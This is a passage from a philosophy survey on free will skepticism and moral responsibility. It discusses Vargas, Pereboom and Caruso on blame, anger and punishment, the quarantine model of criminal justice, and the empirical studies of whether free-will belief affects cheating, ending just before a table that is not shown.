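Vargas's theory needs evidence that people who grow up holding one another responsible become better at recognizing and acting on moral considerations than they would under a realistic alternative. Showing that blame changes behavior isn't enough, because people can behave better out of fear. The alternative has to be something like Pereboom's admonition without basic desert, since few skeptics propose that we ignore wrongdoing. I know of no study that has made this comparison over years of people's lives, and such a study would be very hard to carry out.

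Indirect evidence comes from a 2014 study of 476 jail inmates by June Tangney and colleagues. Inmates who were more prone to guilt about what they had done were less likely to reoffend in the year after release. Those prone to shame about themselves tended to blame other people, which was linked to more reoffending. The findings help Vargas's case if blaming people usually makes them feel guilt, but may count against it if blame often makes them feel shame. The researchers measured the inmates' dispositions and didn't test how they respond to blame. The inmates might also feel guilt without believing they deserve to suffer.

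Experiments also suggest that the effects of punishment depend on the setting. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues had groups in 16 cities play a game in which each person could contribute to a common fund and then pay to reduce other players' earnings. In Boston and Copenhagen, people mostly punished those who contributed little, and cooperation was high. In Athens and Muscat, many people also punished generous contributors, and cooperation was much lower. This fits Vargas's emphasis on circumstances, but it means a justification that works in one society may fail in another.

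*Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility* (Vargas, 2021) describes how such failures could come about. Vargas argues that people need practices of responsibility to cooperate, and that these practices work partly through costly signals. If Ruth's colleague risks her own standing at work to object to what Ines did, she shows that she takes loyalty seriously and can be trusted. Some conditions disrupt this process and weaken the usual case for blame. Condemning a stranger online may be an example, because it takes so little effort or risk that we learn almost nothing about the person doing it. Vargas doesn't think such conditions are common enough to undermine the practice in general.

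Argetsinger and Vargas (2022), in *What's the Relationship Between the Theory and Practice of Moral Responsibility?*, discuss experiments on biases in people's judgments. They argue that it is hard for one theory to guide us in real situations and also explain the foundations of responsibility, unless we treat large parts of ordinary practice as mistaken. For example, if people blame members of one group more readily than others for the same acts, people may learn prejudice from the practice as well as honesty. Ciurria (2024), in *Reclaiming responsibility*, argues that holding people responsible should address oppression as well as improve their agency.

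Vargas accepts that evidence could undermine his case for keeping responsibility, which he writes "is not a warrant in perpetuity" because it depends on our present social world. If people learned to care about one another just as well from admonition alone, and suffered less from it than from blame, his theory would give us a reason to stop blaming.

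## What would remain of morality and personal relationships without basic desert?

Pereboom and Caruso think people could learn to care about one another just as well without blame that assumes basic desert. If Ines betrays Ruth, for example, they think Ruth should object without supposing that Ines deserves to suffer.

### What skeptics drop and what they keep

Caruso and Pereboom reject basic desert for both praise and blame, and this also counts against some emotions. According to Shoemaker, Pereboom would give up resentment, indignation and guilt because he thinks they include the belief that the wrongdoer deserves to be a target of anger. If someone could feel resentment without that belief, skepticism about basic desert would give them no reason to stop.

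Skeptics still judge that the betrayal was wrong. They also still hold people answerable, so Ruth can ask Ines to explain herself. And they keep a kind of blame, which Pereboom's *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021) describes as moral protest. To protest is to oppose someone for acting wrongly, in order to protect people, repair relationships or help the wrongdoer become better. His models for such protest are Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

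Protest works by getting a person to see the reasons against what she did, so it makes sense only if she can respond to reasons. Caruso (2014) explains that Pereboom treats this capacity as the main condition for forward-looking responsibility, whereas many compatibilists treat it as the main condition for basic desert. Pereboom can therefore distinguish Martin from a man having a seizure much as Fischer and Ravizza do.

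Pereboom also suggests replacements for the emotions he would give up. Ruth can feel hurt, shocked or disappointed, and Ines can feel deep sorrow and regret.

### How Ruth could confront Ines

Pereboom adapts McKenna's comparison of blame to a conversation. A wrong act is like an opening remark, blame is the reply, and the wrongdoer then responds with an excuse, a justification or an apology. Suppose Ruth and Ines are both skeptics and meet a week after Ruth finds out.

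Ruth asks why Ines told their manager about the psychiatrist. Ines says she was afraid of losing the promotion. Ruth asks whether she thought it was right, and Ines admits she knew it wasn't. Ruth tells her that it was a betrayal, that it hurt, and that she can't trust Ines with anything private now.

Ines might say that, given her past, she was always going to betray her friend for a promotion. Ruth can agree and say that this is why they need to talk. Whatever led Ines to do it is probably still there and could lead her to do it again. Ruth asks her to work on it, and to tell the manager that a colleague's health should play no part in promotions. If Ines does this and Ruth comes to trust her again, Ruth can forgive her, which for Pereboom means giving up her protest. If Ines laughs it off, Ruth can protect herself by keeping her distance.

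Ruth never says that Ines ought to suffer. She knows the conversation will hurt Ines, but she can justify that by her right to protect herself.

Shoemaker thinks angry people mainly want acknowledgment. If I ruin someone who wronged me, my anger won't be fully satisfied unless he knows why I did it. Shoemaker points out that acknowledgment concerns a past wrong, while Pereboom's aims all concern the future. But Ruth can want both, since she could hardly trust Ines again if Ines didn't understand what she had done.

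### Was Ines obliged to keep the secret?

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", which means that people have an obligation only if they can fulfill it. If determinism is true and the consequence argument is sound, Ines could not have kept the secret, so it seems false that she ought to have kept it.

Pereboom is inclined to accept this conclusion. But he distinguishes using "ought" to demand something of someone from other uses. If we say that a man who has had terrible luck ought to win the lottery, we mean that it would be good if he won, and we aren't demanding anything of him. Similarly, Ruth can tell Ines that she ought not to betray her friends, meaning that it would be better if she didn't and recommending that she not do it again. The recommendation may help cause Ines to behave better.

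Pereboom also separates wrongness from obligation. If a psychopath's disorder makes him unable to avoid deceiving someone, we may doubt that he was obliged to avoid it, but the deception still seems wrong. Pereboom suggests that an act is wrong when it is bad enough, compared with the alternatives, that protest against it is justified, partly by the good that protest can do. This seems backward, since Ruth protests because the betrayal was wrong, and Pereboom admits that his account can't justify protest in that way.

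Nelkin, in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, argues that losing obligation would be worse than losing desert, and that indeterminism wouldn't restore obligation. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that Ines would keep quiet, but nothing about her settled whether she did. By Pereboom's own reasoning about disappearing agents, she would lack control over whether she kept quiet, and obligation seems to require that control.

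Rights would also be in danger, because a right such as Ruth's right to privacy seems to require that other people have a duty to respect it. Pereboom answers that respect for rights can count as a good consequence. But then it might be better to violate one person's right to prevent several other violations. Philippa Foot compared this kind of morality to telling people to make sure there is no shouting, an instruction someone might follow by shouting. Pereboom replies that such violations usually have bad effects of their own. If magistrates frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, for example, people will probably find out and stop trusting the courts. He accepts that his view might still require some changes to ordinary morality.

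Skeptics could avoid most of these problems by conceding less. Pereboom could accept a compatibilist account of the "can" that obligation requires, since his case against responsibility depends on whether people are the sources of their actions, not on whether they could have acted otherwise. An obligation is supposed to guide choices, and it can guide Ines if she is able to recognize a good reason to keep a secret and act on it. People can have that ability even if determinism is true.

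Morris (2023), in *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?*, objects that if people whose actions are determined can have obligations, it is unclear why they can't also be morally responsible. One answer is that basic desert is supposed to justify hurting people, and a person may need more control to lose their protection against harm than to have a duty to keep a secret.

### Choosing when the outcome is already fixed

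A year later, another colleague tells Ines a secret that Ines could use to advance her own career. Ines believes in determinism, so she thinks the past has already fixed what she will do. It may seem irrational for her to deliberate about whether to use the secret.

Caruso explains that, on Pereboom's account, Ines can deliberate rationally if she meets two conditions. First, she must be uncertain what she will do, and must not believe that any option she is considering conflicts with something she takes as settled. Second, she must believe that if she decides one option is best, she will normally take it as a result.

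The condition about the effect of deliberation is a response to an example of van Inwagen's. A man is in a room with two doors and knows that one is locked, but not which. He doesn't know which door he will leave by, yet he can't sensibly deliberate about it, because he doesn't believe that choosing a door means he will get through it. Ines can sensibly deliberate, because she doesn't know which choice the past has fixed and believes that her own thinking will help to produce it.

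This answer is convincing, and it doesn't depend on skepticism, so compatibilists can use it too. If an infallible computer had told Ines what she was going to do, she could no longer treat both options as open. But determinism can be true without anyone having that information.

### Promises, consent and paternalism

Justin Coates argued in *Hard Incompatibilism and the Participant Attitude* (2019) that hard incompatibilism would leave us unable to make sense of why promises bind people, why consent matters, or why it is normally wrong to interfere with people for their own good. All three are important to relationships as we now understand them.

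Promises are the hardest case for Pereboom. Suppose Ines had promised to keep Ruth's secret. Pereboom replaces obligations between friends with commitments, which he describes as recommendations to oneself that one resolves to honor. But I can abandon a resolution to go running whenever I like, whereas only Ruth can release Ines from her promise. Pereboom adds that a friend can protest if the other seems likely to break a commitment. But whether Ruth should protest would then depend on the good it would do, not simply on what Ines promised her.

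Nelkin raises a similar problem for friendship. If Ines had no more obligation to help Ruth in an emergency than to help a stranger, we might doubt that they were friends. Pereboom can say that Ines is committed to helping Ruth and not the stranger. That may be enough while Ines cares about Ruth, but friends also rely on each other when they don't feel very caring.

Consent is easier to explain. Before a surgeon operates, she checks that the patient understands the risks and that nobody has threatened him. She doesn't ask whether he is the ultimate source of his values, and skepticism about free will gives her no obvious reason to.

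Skeptics also have reasons to object to paternalism. If Ruth decides to stop seeing her psychiatrist, Ines can't justify overriding the decision just because it is a product of Ruth's past, since Ines's own opinion is a product of her past too. Ruth probably knows more about her own life, and she would hate being overruled. These are reasons against most interference, but they don't establish that Ruth has a right to make her own mistakes. To defend that right, skeptics would need to accept that other people have a duty not to interfere. Coates's challenge is therefore much stronger against skeptics who give up obligation than against those who give up only basic desert.

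### Love, gratitude and achievement

In *Paradise Lost*, John Milton suggested that God gave his creatures free choice because they could not have loved him without it. Pereboom disagrees, and ordinary cases support him. Parents love a newborn baby without having chosen to. A man would be upset to learn that his wife loved him only because of a drug, since the drug would make her love him whatever he was like. He would probably not be upset to learn that her upbringing had led her to value his kindness.

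Skeptics can also be grateful in the sense of being glad about a kindness and thankful to the person who did it, but they would have to give up the thought that she deserves a reward in the basic sense. Similarly, a skeptic who finishes a marathon after months of training can be proud that her effort worked. But she can't also believe that she deserves more from life than someone who lacked the temperament to train, and some people would find that a real loss.

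Shoemaker questions whether we should accept that loss because of an uncertain theory. Pereboom argues that we should avoid harming wrongdoers even if the case for skepticism is inconclusive, because they might not deserve the harm. Shoemaker points out that for positive attitudes, the cautious policy may be the opposite one. We do little harm if we thank or admire someone more than she deserves, but we could damage valuable relationships by training ourselves not to thank or admire people.

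### Would we be better off without moral anger?

In *How to Live Well without Free Will*, Caruso (2026) argues that rejecting free will can release people from "the burden of moral anger" and make them more compassionate. Pereboom similarly thinks that anger damages relationships and makes wrongdoers resist criticism. He adds that ethnic conflicts often continue partly because each side thinks the other deserves blame for an atrocity. People in danger may still need an aggressive emotion to defend themselves, and for this Pereboom accepts fury, which he says we share with bears and wolves and which involves no thought about desert.

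McCormick disagrees in *The Problem of Blame* (2022), arguing that angry blame can be valuable and that people can deserve it in the basic sense. Her example of Yulia, whose child died in an airstrike, helps explain the view's appeal. If Yulia could express only sadness and concern for the dictator's character, she might seem to be treating her child's death as just a misfortune. Anger makes it clear that someone wronged her. It would also be unfair to expect victims to control their emotions so that the people who hurt them feel less threatened.

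Hieronymi doubts that anger has to involve either desert or a plan to improve anybody. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions*, she describes a man whose self-esteem depends on not having to compete with women as equals, and who complains about "lowering standards" whenever women win promotion. She doesn't believe he could see things differently, but she resents his attitude because it is disrespectful and damages women's careers. She compares this to distrust, which can be reasonable even if someone can't help being unreliable. She also suggests that if angry reactions make things worse, perhaps the people who receive them should become less defensive.

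The comparison with distrust is a good defense of feeling angry, but a weaker one of using anger to hurt someone. If she humiliated the man in public, he could reasonably ask what justified it, and his disrespect might not be enough if he couldn't help it. Skepticism therefore gives us a reason to restrain some expressions of anger, but not necessarily to get rid of the emotion. To argue for getting rid of it, Caruso and Pereboom need evidence that anger does more harm than good.

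Some evidence counts against the skeptics' view of anger. In 2011, Eran Halperin and colleagues reported that they had made some Israelis angry at Palestinians in experiments before a 2007 peace summit. Anger reduced support for compromise among people who already felt a lot of hatred, but increased it among those who felt little. Hatred may therefore be responsible for some of the damage that skeptics blame on anger.

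### Elimination or revision?

Morris argues that skeptics can't consistently say that anything is morally wrong. Pereboom objects that Vargas's revised concept of free will differs from the ordinary one, so it could confuse people and make it harder for them to see that their beliefs about retribution are false. Morris replies that the ordinary concept of wrongness also involves blame and desert. Pereboom once compared moral worth without free will to the value of a car or a work of art, but most people don't mean that kind of value when they call murder wrong. According to Morris, skeptics must either stop making moral claims or accept that they are revising moral concepts, in which case they lose their main objection to Vargas and Dennett.

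Morris supports his account of the ordinary concept with studies in which people who judged an act more wrong also attributed more free will to the person who did it. But this correlation doesn't show that desert is part of what "wrong" means. People can say it is wrong for a four-year-old to torment a cat without thinking the child deserves to suffer. Skeptics can likewise say Ines did wrong and mean much the same as everyone else.

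Morris's charge is more convincing when skeptics talk about "blame" and "responsibility". If jurors might misunderstand Vargas when he says Martin acted freely, they might also misunderstand Pereboom when he says Martin is to blame. By his own standard, Pereboom should explain each time that he doesn't mean basic desert. He and Caruso eliminate the concept of basic desert but revise blame and responsibility.

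What people do matters more than the terms they use. In *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, an interview about Caruso's new book, the physicist and compatibilist Sean Carroll says that he and Caruso disagree about some terminology but are not far apart on the substance (Carroll, 2026). The same is largely true of Pereboom and Vargas, who both want blame to make people better.

Vargas's and Pereboom's views still differ in one practical way. Suppose Ines has changed, has made amends to Ruth and is no longer a danger to anyone. On Vargas's theory, Ines still deserves blame. Pereboom would tell Ruth to let the matter go unless confronting Ines again would do some good.

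## How could crime be dealt with if no one deserves punishment?

Ruth can safely let the matter go because Ines is no longer a danger to anyone. A court may face a harder case, such as a man who has killed someone and will probably kill again. If skeptics are right, he doesn't deserve to suffer for it, but hardly anyone thinks the court should release him.

Free will skeptics reject retributivism, the view that the state may punish offenders simply because they deserve it in the basic sense. The retributivist Michael S. Moore calls safety, deterrence and the other benefits of punishment "a happy surplus". A skeptic can try to justify a sanction by those benefits alone.

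In *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, Caruso reports Pereboom's doubts about two of these attempts. Punishment might educate offenders morally, as it is supposed to educate children, but most adult offenders already know their society's moral code and are harder to change than children are. Punishment might also deter other people. But if that justified it, it could be right to impose a cruel sentence, or to frame an innocent person after a series of unsolved crimes, if doing so prevented enough crime.

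### Harming people on uncertain grounds

Caruso (2018), in *Justice without Retribution*, gives an argument against retributive punishment that doesn't require skepticism to be true.

1. Legal punishment does serious harm, so its justification must meet a high standard of proof.
2. Retributivists justify it by assuming that offenders have basic desert.
3. If that assumption doesn't meet the standard, retributive punishment is seriously wrong, at least on the face of it.
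4. Libertarian and compatibilist defenses of the assumption face strong, unresolved objections and fall far short of the standard.
5. Therefore retributive punishment is unjustified.

Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant committed the crime, and Caruso wants retributivists to prove to the same standard that offenders can deserve to suffer. The legal scholar Stephen Morse argues instead that compatibilism is a reasonable position and that people who reject common sense should have to prove their case. Caruso answers that this rule may be fine for a belief like "the external world exists," but not for one that the state uses to justify severe harm.

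A compatibilist can deny step 4, but he must be nearly certain that compatibilism supports basic desert. Finding compatibilism more likely than not isn't enough, and the disagreement over Professor Plum makes it hard to be nearly certain.

The same standard of proof should apply to whatever replaces retribution. Caruso has argued that his own proposal is exempt because it isn't punitive and its harms are foreseen but not intended. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, replies that a judge who orders detention intends to take away someone's liberty, and that losing it is the harm. It would also be strange to demand more proof for a retributive fine than for decades of detention. Shaw expects Caruso's proposal to meet the standard, since we can be certain that we should prevent a harm without being certain that it will occur. For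 example, it would clearly be right to stop people from pressing a button that had a 10 percent chance of destroying the world.

### Pereboom's quarantine analogy

Pereboom compares dangerous offenders to people who carry dangerous diseases. Caruso's *The Public Health-Quarantine Model* restates and defends the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. People have a right to defend themselves and others against serious threats, including threats from people who are not to blame for them.
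2. This right sometimes allows the state to quarantine carriers of a dangerous disease, who may not be responsible in any sense for catching it.
3. Some offenders are as dangerous as these carriers.
4. The state may therefore sometimes detain such offenders, even if nobody has basic desert.
5. The right of defense allows no more harm than protection requires.
6. The state must therefore restrict less dangerous offenders less, and may not make detention more miserable than safety requires.

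Pereboom adds that fairness requires us to try to rehabilitate the people we detain, just as it requires us to try to cure the people we quarantine. His account rules out the death penalty and the most common kinds of prison. For some minor crimes, it might justify only monitoring.

The right of defense does not justify harming people who pose no threat. Magistrates may not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, even if nobody would find out, because he isn't the source of the danger. Smilansky doubts that skeptics are entitled to this answer, because he thinks the rule against using people depends on believing in their free will and responsibility. Benjamin Vilhauer suggests that people might deserve respect simply as persons, whatever they have done.

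### Caruso's public health model

Health officials provide clean water and vaccines so that they seldom need to quarantine anyone. Caruso thinks criminal justice should likewise aim mainly at prevention, by reducing poverty, homelessness, abuse, addiction and untreated mental illness. A retributivist could support these measures too, but Caruso makes them a central duty of the justice system and treats detention as a sign that the system has failed.

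When prevention fails, his principle of least infringement requires the state to use the least restrictive measure that will protect people. Detained offenders lose their liberty but keep their other rights, including the right to vote. The state must also try to rehabilitate them, preferably by methods that appeal to their reason.

Some people fear that treating crime as a health problem would put doctors in charge of offenders and dehumanize them, much as P. F. Strawson's objective attitude would. *Crime, Public Health, and Inhumane Objectivity* (Elzein, 2025) argues that people can take responsibility without deserving to suffer. A child can take responsibility for feeding a hamster, and an offender can commit himself to making amends. Treatment that denied an offender the chance to take responsibility would be dehumanizing, but so would medical treatment that denied any other patient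 that chance.

### A stabbing and a stolen jacket

Suppose Victor, who has attacked people before when drunk, stabs a stranger outside a bar in front of several witnesses. The stranger barely survives. Lena steals a $60 jacket from a shop. The court sentences below are invented to illustrate the reasoning behind each system.

| System | What determines the sentence | Victor | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
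| Retributive | How wrong the act was and how far the offender was to blame | Eight years, even if he is harmless after three | A small fine, even if she will never steal again |
| Deterrent | What will discourage other people | Whatever term best discourages attacks | A fine of more than $3,000, if shops catch one thief in fifty |
| Quarantine | How dangerous the offender is | Detention and treatment for his drinking until he is safe, perhaps after two years, perhaps after twelve | No detention, and at most some monitoring |

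The deterrent fine is so high because a thief who cares only about money will compare the $60 with the fine multiplied by her chance of paying it. If that chance is one in fifty, the two are equal when the fine is $3,000. Victor's crime is much worse, but attackers whom witnesses can identify are easier to catch, so the system can rely less on severity to deter them. Under quarantine, Victor might serve far less or far more time than a retributivist would give him.

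### Predicting who is dangerous

The right of defense seems to permit detaining dangerous people who haven't yet committed a crime. Michael Corrado, a legal philosopher who is also a skeptic, has pressed this objection for years. Caruso, in *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, replies that screening people for violent tendencies would be invasive and often mistaken, and that governments would probably abuse the power to detain them. He thinks people who have done nothing should have a presumption of harmlessness, like the presumption of innocence. He allows rare exceptions. For example, both he and Corrado would detain a man involuntarily given a drug that makes him virtually certain to kill someone within a week.

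In *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, McCormick (2023) finds Caruso's appeal to innocence puzzling because, if nobody deserves blame, offenders are as innocent as everyone else. Caruso could define "innocent" as posing no threat, but then a person whom an accurate test identified as violent wouldn't be innocent. Since Caruso argues that poverty and abuse lead to crime, McCormick worries that the state might detain people because of injustices they had suffered.

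Caruso's presumption protects people well as long as predictions of who is dangerous are poor. If they improved, he would have to rely on the right to liberty, and explain why it protects a dangerous man with no convictions more than an equally dangerous man who has been convicted. A retributivist can easily answer that only the convicted man has done anything to deserve detention.

Predictions about convicted offenders are also unreliable. *The Quarantine Model and its Limits* (Lavazza, Levin and Farina, 2023) borrows an example from Denise Meyerson. If 400 violent offenders each have a 75 percent chance of reoffending and the state detains them all, it will detain about 100 people who would not have reoffended. Doctors can test for an infection or wait out its incubation period, but no test shows when Victor is safe. In one study, widely used commercial software predicted reoffending no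 better than people with little or no experience of criminal justice.

The comparison with disease is inexact in other ways. In medicine, quarantine is for people who may have been exposed to an infection, and isolation is for people known to have one. A convicted offender resembles both groups, because we know what he did but not what he will do. Mistaken detention could also last years, rather than the few weeks typical of mistaken quarantine. People usually cooperate with quarantine because they gain nothing by spreading a disease, but an offender like Victor probably wouldn't stay at home voluntarily. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Toronto quarantined 13,374 people and found only 27 who didn't comply.

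These differences don't refute Pereboom, because his argument depends on the right of defense and not on every detail of quarantine. *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019) rejects the claim that preventive detention is always worse than quarantine in some respect. Detaining an unrepentant terrorist may do more good than confining someone who probably isn't infected. But the case for detaining Victor, a more typical offender, for twelve years is much less clear.

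### Detention without a fixed end

Corrado also objects that quarantine could last indefinitely. Caruso would set a maximum of about twenty years and allow extensions only if the state could show at regular intervals that the offender was still a serious threat. Norway has a similar system. It sentenced Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011, to 21 years, and can extend his detention by five years at a time. Caruso points out that a retributive system might also hold Breivik for life.

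Caruso expects his model to detain far fewer people overall. He notes that one in seven American prisoners is serving a life sentence or a term they are unlikely to outlive. He also cites a 2016 estimate by the Brennan Center for Justice that 39 percent of American prisoners, about 576,000 people, were held with little public safety rationale.

These figures are a strong argument against American sentencing, but a weaker one for dropping proportionality, the principle that a sentence should match the seriousness of the crime. Caruso calls the principle too vague to protect anyone. Courts in a system committed to proportionality gave Terry Nichols, an accomplice in the Oklahoma City bombing, 161 life sentences. But even a vague limit can rule out extreme cases. If Victor had only punched someone, a retributivist could say that twelve years was plainly too long, however dangerous he was, while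 Caruso would have to trust the people assessing his risk.

### Murderers who are no longer dangerous

Lavazza and colleagues describe a woman named Lora, who is over 45, has a steady job and a family, and hates no one but her mother. She murders her mother, knowing that she will then pose no threat to anyone and that the model will therefore give the state no reason to detain her. Such people exist, such as Vitaly Kaloyev, a Russian architect who in 2004 killed the air traffic controller he blamed for a collision that had killed his family.

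Pereboom once replied to a similar case that people willing to kill once are likely to be violent again, but this is clearly not true of everyone. He now allows fines and short prison terms to deter others, even though this means using people who don't deserve it. But Caruso thinks that detaining dangerous offenders will deter some crime anyway, and that we shouldn't try to justify any further deterrence.

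Neither answer is adequate for murder. A few months in prison may not deter someone like Lora, and Caruso's model would release her. Pereboom could allow longer sentences, but he would then rely on the deterrence theory he criticized.

Victims may also suffer if the state quickly releases offenders who are no longer dangerous. McCormick imagines a student, Brock, who sexually assaults another student, Aaliyah. If a judge decides that the trial has taught Brock not to do it again, it seems that under Caruso's model he would return to the small college where they share classes. Caruso could reply that the state may keep Brock away from the college to protect Aaliyah. But if she wants the state to show that the assault mattered, keeping him away may not be enough.

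### Would fair detention be too pleasant?

Saul Smilansky sees a much more general problem with deterrence. In *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011), he argues that if offenders don't deserve detention, justice requires the state to compensate them generously for it. Prisons would have to become very pleasant, which he calls "funishment". These prisons would deter fewer people, so there would be more crime, more victims and more offenders to compensate. Smilansky concludes that nobody could seriously consider putting hard determinism into practice.

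If the state fully compensated offenders for detention, they would be no worse off detained than free, and the threat of detention would deter nobody. His conclusion would then be hard to avoid. Skeptics therefore have to explain why the state owes offenders less than full compensation.

Neil Levy replied in 2012 that we owe compensation for wrongs, not for harms, and that justified detention isn't a wrong. But Feinberg's hiker, who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard, does nothing wrong and still owes the owner compensation. A better reply is that a clear public law gives people who can respond to reasons a fair chance to avoid detention. This could reduce what the state owes them without implying that they deserve to suffer. The state would still have to provide decent conditions, and probably help after release.

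Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues (2020) studied Norway, where prisons are relatively comfortable. Norwegian courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges send more people to prison than others. Among defendants whose sentence depended on which judge they got, the study estimated that prison reduced the chance of a new criminal charge within five years by nearly 30 percentage points. The reduction came from people who had not been working beforehand, many of whom then took part in job training and found work.

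Norway's results may not apply elsewhere. In 2021 Damon Petrich and colleagues reviewed 116 studies and found that custody had no effect on reoffending, or slightly increased it, compared with sanctions such as probation.

The Norwegian study suggests that a humane prison can reduce reoffending, but it doesn't answer Smilansky's objection, because it didn't measure how many other people the threat of prison deters. It also raises a problem for Caruso's preference for the mildest measure, because for jobless defendants, prison with training worked better than the milder sentences they would otherwise have received. Training without prison might work just as well, but Bhuller and colleagues couldn't test this.

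### Corrado's alternative

Corrado agrees that nobody deserves punishment but thinks quarantine gives the state too much power. *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections* (Lemos, 2024) explains Corrado's alternative, "correction". The law would set minimum and maximum terms in advance, and the state could detain mentally competent people only if they had broken the law or clearly intended to harm someone. Terms would be short but deliberately harsh, and longer for repeat offenders. Afterwards the state would compensate the people it had detained for their lost liberty, as it compensates people whose land it takes for a road.

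The harshness is an essential part of correction, not a side effect like the pain of surgery. It is supposed to lead offenders to reconsider how they live while leaving the decision to them. Victor would know his release date from the start and wouldn't need to convince a psychologist that he had changed to be released.

Lemos doubts that well-informed people would prefer this system. People from poor and violent neighborhoods would probably face a higher risk of detention, including mistaken detention. Someone who expects quarantine to offer better protection, a low risk of being detained, and comfortable conditions is therefore judging it too favorably.

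Corrado is right that a fixed maximum protects people from bad predictions. But he has to show, to the standard Caruso demands of retributivists, that deliberate harshness makes offenders reconsider their lives. The studies Petrich reviewed give little reason to expect that. Corrado also faces Smilansky's problem, because an offender who expects generous payment may not mind a short, harsh term. The state could keep fixed maximum terms, the best part of his proposal, and make the conditions humane.

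### Has neuroscience weakened retributive law?

In 2004 Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted that neuroscience would change the law by changing how people think about blame. They accepted that legal rules don't require libertarian free will, since courts ask mainly whether a defendant was rational enough to be responsible. But they thought people support retribution because of a belief that the mind is independent of physical causes. They expected this belief to weaken as neuroscientists explained decisions in more detail, and the law to come to aim at good consequences instead. Morse disagrees, because the law treats people as creatures who act for reasons, and explaining how the brain makes this possible doesn't show that people don't act for reasons.

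In 2012, Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues asked 181 American judges to sentence a fictional psychopath for a violent assault. Some judges also read expert testimony that genes and abnormal brain function had contributed to his psychopathy. They gave an average sentence of 12.8 years, compared with 13.9 years among the other judges. Both averages were well above the roughly nine years the judges said they usually gave for this crime, apparently because they thought a psychopath was more dangerous.

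In a similar experiment with 372 German judges, published in 2015, Johannes Fuss and colleagues found that biological evidence lowered judgments of legal responsibility but didn't shorten prison sentences. It also raised the share of judges who ordered the offender into a secure psychiatric hospital from 6 to 23 percent.

These experiments don't fully test Greene and Cohen's prediction that people would change their minds about everyone, because an abnormal brain may count as an ordinary excuse. Shariff's participants did recommend much shorter sentences after reading Crick's argument against free will. But when Oliver Genschow and colleagues gave 87 professional judges a text against free will, the judges' belief in free will fell and their sentences didn't change.

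The law has not changed as Greene and Cohen expected. Caruso notes that the American Law Institute recently made desert the main principle for sentencing in its Model Penal Code, which many states use as a guide. Greene and Cohen gave no deadline, so their prediction could still come true. If it does, the German results suggest that some offenders may be detained longer, because a judge who blames a man less for his violence may also be more afraid of what he will do.

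## Should belief in free will be kept up even if it is false?

Greene and Cohen welcomed the prospect that neuroscience would weaken belief in free will, but Saul Smilansky thinks we should dread it. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), he argues for illusionism, the view that libertarian free will doesn't exist, that most people believe in it anyway, and that we are lucky they do.

### What the illusion is supposed to protect

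Smilansky accepts part of compatibilism and part of hard determinism. Martin could respond to reasons when he stole from his grandmother, but Nora may have had a craving that nothing would have stopped. Smilansky agrees with compatibilists that this difference matters and that it would be unjust to treat the two alike. But he thinks the difference is shallow, because Martin didn't choose whatever made him a person who would steal. He concludes that even a fair punishment is partly unjust, since it is ultimately Martin's bad luck that he is the one punished.

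He doubts that most people could keep both these truths in mind and live well. He compares the compatibilist distinctions to delicate plants that need the greenhouse of illusion.

Smilansky wants to protect respect for innocence, among other things. Most of us think a court must not convict an innocent man, even to prevent a riot. Smilansky thinks we feel this so strongly because we see a deep difference between the innocent and the guilty. If people came to believe that the guilty are ultimately innocent too, they might feel less horror at punishing someone who had done nothing.

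Giving up belief in free will could also damage self-respect. A man who quit drinking ten years ago may be prouder of that than of anything else. If he decides that his past made his recovery inevitable, he may see it as something that happened to him. Smilansky calls such a change "extremely damaging to our view of ourselves". Pereboom replies that people also value themselves for intelligence or beauty, which they never chose. That is true, but the man's pride in his recovery isn't much like pride in his looks.

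Finally, Smilansky worries that people might make less effort to resist temptation. At the cash machine, Martin might think that whatever he does, it will turn out that he couldn't have done anything else. He would then have an excuse before he had acted. He would be wrong to conclude that resisting was pointless, but Smilansky expects people to make such mistakes.

Smilansky thinks people already have the illusion of libertarian free will, and he asks whether we should disturb it. But surveys haven't settled whether most people believe in libertarian free will, and if most are compatibilists, there is little illusion to protect. His argument also requires that people would behave worse if they stopped believing in free will, which psychologists have tried to test.

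### Cheating and helping

Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, had 30 students read a passage by Francis Crick. Half read that free will is an illusion, and the others read about consciousness. The students then did 20 mental arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenter said that a fault would make each answer appear unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to try to solve the problems honestly. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14.0 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

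Doing nothing counted as cheating in this experiment, so the passage may only have made students passive. In a second experiment, with 122 students, cheating took some effort. Some students spent a minute on each of 15 statements such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers". They then worked on exam problems, marked their own answers, shredded the sheets, and took a dollar for each correct answer while the experimenter was out of the room. They took more money than students who had read other statements, and more than students whose answers the experimenter marked. But Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each small group took in total, so one or two students who took a lot could have raised a group's average.

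In 2009 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported similar results for helping. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* (Genschow, 2023) describes their studies. In one, each of 64 people read 15 sentences that supported free will, supported determinism, or were about something else, then rated how likely they would be to help in six situations, such as when someone asks to use their phone. Those who had read the sentences supporting determinism were less willing to help. In another study, of 52 people, those who believed more strongly in free will offered more hours of help to a student whose parents had died in a car crash. Both studies measured only what people said they would do.

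### The replications

These results were widely reported, but other researchers had trouble repeating them. In 2015, Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla found no effect on cheating. *Many Labs 5* (2020) then tested whether the arguments in the Crick passage had been too hard to follow. Neither the original passage nor an easier one changed what the 621 participants believed or how much they cheated.

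In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues ran five studies, three of which measured cheating. Participants solved 15 problems on paper, saw the correct answers, and reported their own scores, knowing that the ten highest scorers would receive $10. The table gives the fall in belief in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's belief scores vary.

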